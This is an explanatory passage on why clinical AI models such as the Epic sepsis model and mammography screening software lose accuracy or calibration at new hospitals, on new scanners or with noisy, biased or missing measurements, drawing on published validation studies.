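The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied case of a model at new hospitals. Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for hospital records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Version 1 was a logistic regression that gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

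In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it alerted in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified just 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

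The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the fall in AUC to differences in how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined and timed sepsis, so the fall does not measure the effect of a new population. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and had set the onset at the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Version 1 of the tool used antibiotics as a predictor, so those later scores could rise simply because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

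The choice of time window can affect the results just as much. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) evaluated version 1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. For the same alerts, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6% when they looked for sepsis within 6 hours of an alert, but 41.5% and 31.4% when they looked at the whole hospital stay. The whole-stay figures are generous because half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

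Most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black, and many were poor. Ostermayer and colleagues think that differences between these patients and the population Epic used to develop the alert probably contributed to the weak results. Their study cannot confirm this, because they also defined sepsis differently from Epic and did not compare the alert's accuracy between ethnic groups.

### The Epic Sepsis Model: different patients

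COVID-19 changed the patients while the model and the hospitals stayed the same. The University of Michigan switched off the Epic sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Nurses had reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but the number of alerts per day still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

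Part of the increase in the share arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the 6,634 remaining patients would give a share of only 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% must come from additional alerts.

The study did not measure whether those alerts were correct. More than a quarter of the patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. Even then, hospitals had designed their response to the alert for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not have suited patients with a viral infection.

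The Epic sepsis model seems to perform worse on sicker patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

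Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

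| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The local tuning did not make scores comparable across hospitals.

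The table also shows that prevalence alone is a poor guide to how many alerts will be correct. A smaller share of alerts was correct at Michigan than at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan. This was because 17% of patients without sepsis set off an alert at Michigan, compared with only 4% at MetroHealth. Michigan's data came from a large referral hospital, where many patients without sepsis are still seriously ill.

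A comparison within one health system shows the same effect more clearly, since every patient got the same version of the model and the same threshold. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34. The positive predictive value was 22.9% in the younger patients and 13.7% in the older ones, whereas the prior-odds correction would have predicted about 76% for the older group. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group but only 67.8% in the older one, so the assumption behind the correction was badly wrong here. The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, but the resulting error is too small to explain the gap.

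The best evidence on how much of the Epic model's trouble is due to shift comes from the four health systems, where version 1 kept running in the background after version 2 replaced it. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Wong and colleagues used the same written definition of sepsis and the same evaluation method at every site, so the remaining explanations for the spread are differences in patients and in hospital practice.

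Hospital practice affects the results. The definition counted sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a hospital that orders them more readily will record more sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available yet. Patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period had no usable score before their sepsis began, so the study had to exclude them. They made up 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan and 10% at Emory, and the published AUC does not include them.

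Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four systems. But these results are for a tuned model, so they don't show how version 2 would perform at a hospital that skipped the tuning. Clinicians also saw its alerts during the study, and those alerts could have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

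### Counting patients or counting predictions

The Boston hospitals used version 2 without tuning it and did not show its scores to clinicians. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC for the same patients in two ways and got 0.86 with one method and 0.62 with the other.

The first method counts patients, using the highest score in the 8 hours before onset for each patient with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Someone who had several false alerts on Monday and developed sepsis on Friday therefore counts as one success if the score was high on Friday, and the false alerts are not counted. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which gave the model little time to produce a false alert.

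The second method counts each hourly prediction during the stay separately. It takes the highest score of the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis begins in the next eight. This is closer to what a doctor faces when an alert appears. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to reduce interruptions for staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alert silenced a later correct one.

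The four-system study found a smaller drop, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when it counted predictions with a 12-hour window. Those systems had tuned the model, and the Boston study averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay, so it is unclear whether the tuning or the scoring method matters more. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that neither scoring method is right for every purpose. A hospital making a watch list of high-risk patients may care whether the model ever flags them, while a nurse answering each alert needs to know how many are false.

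These differences make any single figure for the Epic model hard to interpret. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the model. Epic fairly objected that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The average also combines studies with different designs and populations.

### Good ranking with poor probabilities

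A model can rank patients just as well at a new hospital and still give them the wrong probabilities. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a model for people with thyroid cancer who are about to receive radioactive iodine. It predicts whether the cancer will stop responding to that treatment. They built it with data from 302 patients at a hospital in Nanjing and tested it on 122 patients at another hospital in the same province.

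The AUC was 0.896 on held-out patients in Nanjing and 0.892 at the second hospital. But the average predicted risk at the second hospital was 24.1%, and 14.8% of patients had the outcome. Among the 43 patients in the highest risk group, the average predicted risk was 68%, and 37% had the outcome.

The prior-odds correction would not have helped, because the outcome was about equally common at both hospitals. But TERT promoter mutations, which strongly raise the model's predicted risk, were present in 24% of patients at the second hospital and only 7.5% of the training patients. Median follow-up was also shorter at the second hospital, at 16 months compared with more than 30 in Nanjing. The study counted the outcome whenever it occurred during follow-up, so some patients whose risk appeared overestimated may not have been followed long enough for their cancer to become resistant.

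The model's predictions were also too extreme at the second hospital, where the calibration slope was 0.304. Researchers calculate this slope by fitting a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds that the model predicted. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.304, if one patient's predicted odds are 100 times higher than another's, their real odds differ only by a factor of about four.

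The slope was already 0.366 on the held-back patients in Nanjing, so the model was overconfident before it was used at the second hospital, most likely because it had only 32 patients with the outcome to learn from. The average error changed direction at the second hospital. In Nanjing, the model had underestimated the risk, predicting 7.3% on average when the true figure was 15.6%. All of these estimates are rough because there were only 14 outcomes in the Nanjing test and 18 at the second hospital.

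Tan and colleagues kept the 24.5% threshold from the training data, and the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell from 82% to 40%. The error could affect care, since a doctor might order more scans or reconsider further iodine treatment for flagged patients. The model's ranking of patients is good enough to be useful, but the second hospital would have to recalibrate the model before anyone relied on its percentages.

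### Hospital-specific shortcuts

Some models do worse at a new hospital because they have learned to recognise the hospitals in their training data. Suppose developers train a pneumonia model on 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 300 patients at the first hospital have pneumonia but only 10 at the second. A model that used no information about the lungs and gave every X-ray from the first hospital a higher score would have an AUC of about 0.78 on the combined data. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

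Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, tested how well pneumonia models work on X-rays from other hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Neural networks could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly. A pneumonia model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

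During the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the collections helped predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such models relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on the patient's position.

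Shortcuts can also be medically plausible, which makes them harder to notice. For example, Zhang and colleagues suspected that their network used the catheter site to predict pneumothorax, and version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotic orders. A test set from the development hospital will not expose such a shortcut, because it works there too.

### Use in children

Sepsis is much rarer in children who come to an emergency department than in the adults described above. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluated a commercial model for children at two emergency departments. After the hospitals introduced it, 0.34% of visits (1,114 of 331,061) involved sepsis. At that prevalence, even a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of only 3%.

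The model performed worse than its vendor had reported. The researchers point to local workflows and documentation as well as to the patients. Care still improved somewhat after the model was introduced. Children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids 17 minutes earlier on average and antibiotics about 10 minutes earlier, although the antibiotic result was borderline. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Staff also met briefly after each alert, which may have helped as much as the model's score did.

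### Sepsis Watch: a model that transferred well

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University in North Carolina trained on its own records from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio during 2020 and 2021. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports AUCs of 0.882 and 0.943 from two earlier tests at Duke. The model therefore ranked patients about as well in a different state, five years later and during a pandemic.

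Two features of the study made success more likely. The researchers, who included the model's developers, kept their existing definition of sepsis, which removed one of the main problems in the Epic studies. They also tested the model only on patients who came through an emergency department, and only for the first 36 hours. Version 2 of the Epic model had its highest AUCs, 0.90 and 0.92, at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, so high figures in this setting may be due as much to the patients as to the model.

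Valan and colleagues also found similar performance in Black and white patients. They attribute this to diverse training data, since 30% of patients in the Duke records were Black, and cite dermatology research in which more diverse training images improved results on diverse patients. They did not train a version on less diverse data for comparison, so their study offers little evidence for that explanation.

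Even here, the operating threshold did not transfer as well as the ranking. The preprint reports that if each department chose the threshold at which 20% of alerts are correct, sensitivity would be 76%, 71% and 61% at three departments but only 27% at the fourth. It also gives 84% for the first department at the same precision, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fourth department's sensitivity is much lower either way. That department also had the highest AUC, 0.960. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which would make it harder to reach 20% correct alerts without raising the threshold and missing cases. Valan and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run the model without showing its alerts to staff on duty, then use the results to choose the threshold.

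## Changed imaging equipment: the evidence from breast screening

A model can receive unfamiliar inputs without moving to a new hospital, because hospitals replace their scanners and manufacturers update the software. Some of the clearest evidence comes from breast screening programmes, which X-ray large numbers of mostly healthy women on several kinds of machine and record who turned out to have cancer. In the United Kingdom, two people normally read each mammogram, and cases on which they disagree go to arbitration. The recall rate is the share of women called back for further tests.

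### From pixel values to recalls

A mammography machine passes X-rays through the breast onto a detector. The signal at each point depends on the breast, the dose and the grid that blocks scattered X-rays. Detectors differ in sharpness and noise, and they age. Software then turns the raw measurements into a picture suited to the human eye, for example by removing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. The same breast can therefore produce different pixel values on two machines, or on one machine before and after an update.

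Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) explain in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* that AI companies mostly build their products on processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones for long. They collected the settings of 498 British machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some hospitals had set their Siemens machines to 80% of the standard dose and others to as much as 150%. On one Fujifilm machine, technicians had imaged the same plastic test object before and after a processing update, using almost identical X-ray settings, and the later image had visibly higher contrast. The audit did not run any AI software on the images, so it does not show how much these differences affect AI results.

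An invented example shows why it could matter a great deal. Suppose that a model's scores for women without cancer follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores for women with cancer follow the same curve centred on 2.5. A threshold of 1.645 recalls 5% of the women without cancer. An update then moves every score by the same amount, and nobody changes the threshold:

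| Change in every score | Women without cancer recalled | Women with cancer recalled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 64% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
| +0.5 | 13% | 91% | 0.96 |
| +1 | 26% | 97% | 0.96 |

Many more healthy women score just below the threshold than just above it, so a modest rise in scores more than doubles the recalls without changing the AUC. Raising the threshold by the same amount would eliminate all the extra recalls, but only because the update raised the scores of women with and without cancer equally.

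In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a model's threshold on images from Hologic machines and then applied it to images from three other manufacturers. The AUC stayed about as high, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. It also changed when they artificially sharpened images to imitate a software update.

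### A scanner upgrade in Scotland

In 2023, researchers in Aberdeen reported how a real equipment upgrade affected Mia, a commercial AI product made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. They ran Mia on 55,916 past screens from one region of the Scottish screening service, so its output had no effect on any woman's care.

Mia gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the preset threshold for recall was 0.1117. Its AUC was 0.95, which would normally count as very good, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all five machines in the region. But nobody had evaluated it on this Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions.

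The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the screens to work out a threshold for the site, and the company arrived at 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's recalls by month at this threshold, they saw a sudden jump on four of the five machines. The image metadata showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade to between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The first human reader's rate changed little, from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after.

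A change in the patients is an unlikely explanation, because the machines received the upgrade at different times and the recall rate for each machine jumped when it was upgraded. Mia itself did not change during the study. The upgrade included several image enhancements, and the researchers could not tell which was responsible.

Kheiron then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those from after it. The researchers tested them on the 45,444 screens that they had not used to set them:

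| | Recall rate | Cancers found, of 303 | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 1.4% |
| Mia, version-specific thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 10.7% |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. They would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancer the screening service missed and who were diagnosed before the next round. But a recall rate of 13.0% is still above the 9% that the British programme accepts, and the researchers concluded that Mia would work best alongside human readers.

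The screens from the upgraded machines also included too few cancers to set the second threshold, so the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 more cancer cases from one machine to make the estimate less noisy. A screening centre that has just upgraded its machines would not have those cases yet, since fewer than one screen in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis.

### Twelve screening sites in London

Google's mammography system had a similar problem when its developers ran it on new patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes an initial retrospective test on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system identified 54% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months of the screen, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and its specificity was only slightly lower.

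They then connected the system to two of these services, which screen women at 12 sites in London, and processed 9,266 cases between November 2023 and February 2024. This phase was prospective but observational, so the output again did not influence care.

Kelly and colleagues had set a separate threshold for each service using historical data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks they found that the system was recalling far more women than the readers were, and they adjusted both thresholds:

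| | AI recall rate, initial threshold | First reader, same period | AI recall rate, adjusted threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The team aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met this target, but service 2 was still more than five points above. Yet the AUC, counting only screen-detected cancers, was 0.98 in both the retrospective and prospective phases. In live use, the excess recalls would have gone to human arbitration, which the team examined in a companion study.

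The retrospective results had already pointed to the imaging machine as a likely cause. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Scotland, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Kheiron had also calibrated Mia on the older model before the Scottish test. Two unrelated products therefore produced high recall rates on the same newer machine, so the problem is less likely to be specific to either product. However, the two Hologic models in the British data imaged different women, so the machine may not explain the whole difference.

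Since 2016, the equipment in London had changed, and the human readers had also become more specific, especially at service 2, which means that they recalled fewer women without cancer. The recall rate that the system was supposed to approach had therefore changed too. The mix of patients varied from week to week, and cancer was more common after the adjustment than before it. With only 73 cancers in the whole deployment, Kelly and colleagues could not measure how much each of these changes contributed.

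They adjusted the thresholds using recall rates because the women's final outcomes were not yet known. This method works when a system recalls too many women, as it did here, but a recall rate cannot show how many cancers a system misses.

### Falsely low scores in Switzerland

In the Scottish and London studies, scores were too high, so the error showed up as a flood of recalls. The opposite error is harder to see. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found it in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a retrospective study of 22,673 mammograms from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. They used ProFound AI, a commercial product that scores each case from 0 to 100, on images from three kinds of machine. They looked for the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all machines together and then for each one:

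| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all images | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Device-specific threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

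At the common threshold, the software missed more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found on images from Philips machines. It also flagged the fewest cases on these images, close to the recall rate of a human reader, so it would seem to perform best on them if judged only by workload. A programme that relied on the software might not discover the missed cancers until the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screen.

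Differences between the women do not seem to explain the low scores. After adjusting for age, breast density, family history and other factors, Blum and colleagues still found an average score of 6.4 on Philips machines, compared with 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on GE.

Device-specific thresholds reduced the share of cases flagged across all machines from 18.6% to 12.7% and the number of missed cancers from 16 to 14. But the software still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips images. In the invented example above, a new threshold fixed the problem completely because all scores had moved by the same amount. But on the Philips machines, the scores of cancers had fallen much closer to those of healthy women. A threshold below 16 would have caught more cancers, but it would also have flagged more women without cancer.

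The size of this failure is uncertain because there were only 33 cancers. When two cancers diagnosed after a negative screen were added, the software's sensitivity on Philips images was 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues also had too few cancers to test the thresholds on separate images, so the thresholds would probably do somewhat worse on new images. The comparison also favours the radiologists, because all 33 cancers were ones they had found.

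The cause is also unproven. An executive at iCAD, which makes ProFound AI, told the researchers that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the software may have seen few Philips images. The company has not published the details. Differences in image processing or in how staff positioned the women could also have contributed. The product was licensed for all three machines, and the screening programme initially did not know about the difference.

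The scores could also mislead radiologists who see them. Half of the cancers on Philips images scored 28 or less, whereas a quarter of all Siemens images, most of them from healthy women, scored 21 or more. A radiologist who had learned what the scores mean on Siemens images could easily dismiss a cancer on a Philips image. Blum and colleagues conclude that some programmes may have to stop using the software on certain machines.

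Roschewitz and colleagues proposed an automatic correction that converts each score from a new scanner into the score at the same percentile on the old one. If the top 5% of cases score above 0.4 on the new scanner and above 0.2 on the old one, a new score of 0.4 becomes 0.2. The method needs no diagnoses, and in their tests about 250 cases from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity. But like a new threshold, it keeps the scores in the same order, so a cancer that ranks below many healthy women on the new scanner will still rank below them. It could also hide a real difference, for example if the new scanner serves women with a higher risk of cancer. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, so independent tests would be useful.

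### When the ranking fails as well

The commercial products in Scotland and London kept a high AUC on unfamiliar machines, but this is not guaranteed. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of screening software and obtained an average AUC of 0.890, but they estimated that the AUC in a new study could plausibly lie between 0.731 and 0.960.

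Research models trained on a single collection can do far worse. Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five networks on digitised X-ray films from the United States. They discarded one that had not learned the task and tested the other four on public collections from China, India and the United Kingdom. Every AUC fell by between 0.165 and 0.320. ResNet-50, a standard design, had the best result on the American images, but its AUC dropped from 0.867 to 0.568 on the collection from China, 0.547 on the one from India and 0.630 on the one from the United Kingdom. At a specificity of 95%, it found 47% of the cancers on the American images but only 11% to 14% on the others.

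A network first trained on mammograms and their written reports did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on the American images but significantly better on the Chinese and Indian ones. Anyone choosing between the two models by the American results would therefore have picked the worse one for China and India.

Although the title mentions sensors, the benchmark cannot show how much of the loss in performance came from differences between them. The collections also differed in their patients, in how they defined a cancer, and in their share of malignant cases, which was 40% in the American collection and 70%, 23% and 16% in the others. The British images were digitised films like the American ones, yet the AUC fell sharply. The American figures are also probably a little too favourable, because the researchers used the same images to choose the best stage of each network's training and to report its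 performance. These were small research models tested on existing images, so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform in a clinic.

### Simulating a new scanner

Ideally, a hospital would know how well a model works with a new scanner before using the two together on patients. Testing this directly requires many labelled images from that scanner, which the hospital may not have. Developers therefore often run stress tests, altering existing images, for instance by blurring them or raising the contrast, and checking whether performance drops. These changes may look nothing like the ones a different scanner makes.

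Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tried to produce more realistic changes. They trained a generative model on images labelled with the scanner that took them. The model compresses an image into a set of numbers, replaces the scanner label with a different one and rebuilds the image. The aim is to show the same breast as the other scanner would have imaged it.

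The team trained networks on mammograms from the Selenia Dimensions and compared their performance on these synthetic images with their performance on real images from three other scanners. The task was to classify breast density, not to find cancer. In 96% of the combinations of network and scanner, performance on the synthetic images correctly predicted whether performance on the real images would rise or fall. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.69.

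They were less good at predicting the size of the change. For one scanner, the average error was 0.003 in AUC, compared with 0.013 for the best of the simple alterations. For another, the two methods had similar errors, 0.031 and 0.033, and for the third the simple alterations were slightly more accurate. The generative model also needs images from the target scanner, although the images don't need diagnoses. It could therefore help a hospital adding a scanner already in use elsewhere, but not one about to install a software version nobody has used yet.

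The mammography tests also measured only the change in AUC. In Scotland, Mia had an AUC of 0.95 but recalled almost half of the women. To detect that kind of failure, a stress test would also have to apply the operating threshold and count the recalls.

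## Noisy, biased and missing measurements, and checks on input quality

The mammography machines in Scotland, London and Switzerland produced images that radiologists could read. Clinical models also receive measurements that are wrong or missing. A patient may move during a heart tracing, or a technician may misplace an electrode. Some sensors read too high on darker skin, and sometimes nobody has ordered a blood test that the model uses. Software can catch some of these faults by checking the input before anyone uses the model's prediction.

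### Noise and movement

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records voltages of about a thousandth of a volt on the skin. Muscles near the electrodes also produce voltages, breathing makes the trace drift up and down, and electrical equipment adds a hum. The model receives the sum. Wearable optical sensors shine light into the skin and measure how the returning light changes with each pulse, but the light also changes when the sensor slides across the wrist. Someone who takes two steps a second can produce a regular wave at 120 cycles per minute, and a model that estimates heart rate may return 120 beats per minute when the heart is beating at 90.

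Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, tested a commercial ECG machine with a built-in AI model. The model uses ten seconds of normal rhythm to estimate the risk that a person has already had episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can come and go. It returns one of four risk levels. The researchers first ran 60 stored recordings through the model again and got the same level every time, so any later differences had to come from the recordings. They then compared two ECGs taken within four minutes of each other in 149 patients. The level changed in 51% of patients, usually by one step but in 5% by two.

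In 30 other people, the researchers deliberately added noise through deep breathing, hand gripping or nearby electrical devices. With each type of noise, the level moved by two or three steps in three or four people. But it also moved that far in four people when the researchers repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes later. The added noise therefore had no visible effect beyond the ordinary variation between recordings, which was already large. Hamada and colleagues suggest that the model may be too sensitive to normal variation because its developers used only one ECG per person.

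Nobody in this test was walking around, so it provides little evidence about wearables. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* notes that most studies of heart-rhythm models report accuracy only on clean recordings, and few count false alarms in healthy people going about their day. Some developers clean the signal before the model uses it. In one example from the review *From wrist to heart*, a neural network raised the accuracy of heartbeat detection in armband recordings from 61% to 92%. According to the review, it is still uncertain whether cleaner signals reduce false alerts.

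### Misplaced and swapped electrodes

A standard ECG has 12 traces, called leads, which the machine computes from ten electrodes. Lead I is a simple difference:

lead I = voltage at the left arm − voltage at the right arm

Lead I of an ECG records the voltage difference between the two arms, so it appears upside down if a technician swaps the arm cables. Leads II and III, which compare each arm with the left leg, change places. The traces are as sharp as before, but the model's input looks like a recording of a different heart.

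*Myocardial Infarction Simulated From Improper Telemetry (MISFIT)* describes a man whose ECG after an operation suggested a heart attack. Someone had swapped the arm electrodes, and a later ECG showed no sign of a heart attack. Misplaced electrodes can also hide disease. The same report cites a study of ten volunteers, one of whom had signs of an old heart attack on the ECG. When the researchers moved the chest electrodes up by one rib space, that person's ECG looked normal.

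Hamada and colleagues also moved the chest electrodes by one rib space. The risk level changed by two or three steps in 7 of the 30 people when the electrodes were too low and in 5 when they were too high, compared with 4 for a plain repeat recording. One person went from high risk to low. The researchers conclude that placement affects the result, but with so few people, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance. Agreement with the first recording, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for both the raised electrodes and the plain repeat, and 0.33 for the lowered electrodes, with wide margins of error.

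ECG machines do not reliably warn of such mistakes. In the hospital described in *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, the machine's automatic reading detected none of the misplacements that human readers had agreed on. *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG* lists several rules for detecting misplacements, including one for a swap of the right arm and right leg cables. This swap makes lead II almost flat, so software can check whether lead II spans less than 185 microvolts from its lowest to its highest point.

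Fayn and Rubel (2020), in *False Alarm Reduction in Self-Care by Personalized Automatic Detection*, use an earlier ECG from the same person to detect swapped cables. Their software simulates six possible swaps on the new recording and compares all the versions with the old one. If a simulated swap matches the old ECG better than the new recording does, someone has probably mixed up the cables. The method needs a correct earlier ECG, which a new patient may not have. Staff training and technical improvements can also reduce cable swaps. *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals* cites a programme of both that cut them from 4.8% to 1.2%.

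### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through a finger and measures how strongly each signal varies with the pulse. It then converts the ratio of these two variations into a percentage, using a table that its manufacturer built from measurements on volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and pulse oximeters read too high more often in patients with darker skin.

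The effect on a model depends on how strongly it relies on saturation. Take another invented model, this time for the need for intensive care:

log-odds = −2 + 0.4 × (95 − saturation)

A patient whose true saturation is 88% should have log-odds of 0.8, or a probability of 69%. If the oximeter shows 92%, the log-odds are −0.8 and the model returns 31%. This is below the 50% threshold, so the system gives no alert.

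Averaging many readings from the same device tends to cancel out random noise but does not remove a constant error. MedROAD V3, which Boulanger (2026) describes in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, predicts deterioration in heart patients in intensive care. It summarises each vital sign over five minutes by its mean, standard deviation, minimum and rate of change. If an oximeter reads four points too high throughout, the mean and minimum rise by four, while the standard deviation and rate of change stay the same. The model receives the same four numbers as it would for a patient whose oxygen saturation really was four points higher.

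Retraining the model on the biased readings would solve only part of the problem. Unless its inputs indicate which patients the bias affects, the model's risk estimates will be correct on average but too low for patients whose oximeters read too high and somewhat too high for everyone else.

### Missing values

In the intensive-care data that Boulanger used, a recent lactate result was missing for 55% of the five-minute periods, and a recent blood pH for 62%. Many models need a number for every input, so software fills in the missing values, which is called imputation.

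Suppose a patient has a lactate of 6, but nobody has measured it, and the software fills in a healthy value of 1.5. The sepsis model computes −3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = −1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 14%, instead of the 86% it would give for a lactate of 6. The screen would show the same 14% if the laboratory had measured a lactate of 1.5.

Using the patient's last known result seems safer, but much depends on the details. MedROAD V3 reduces the weight of a laboratory result as it gets older. For lactate, the limit is eight hours:

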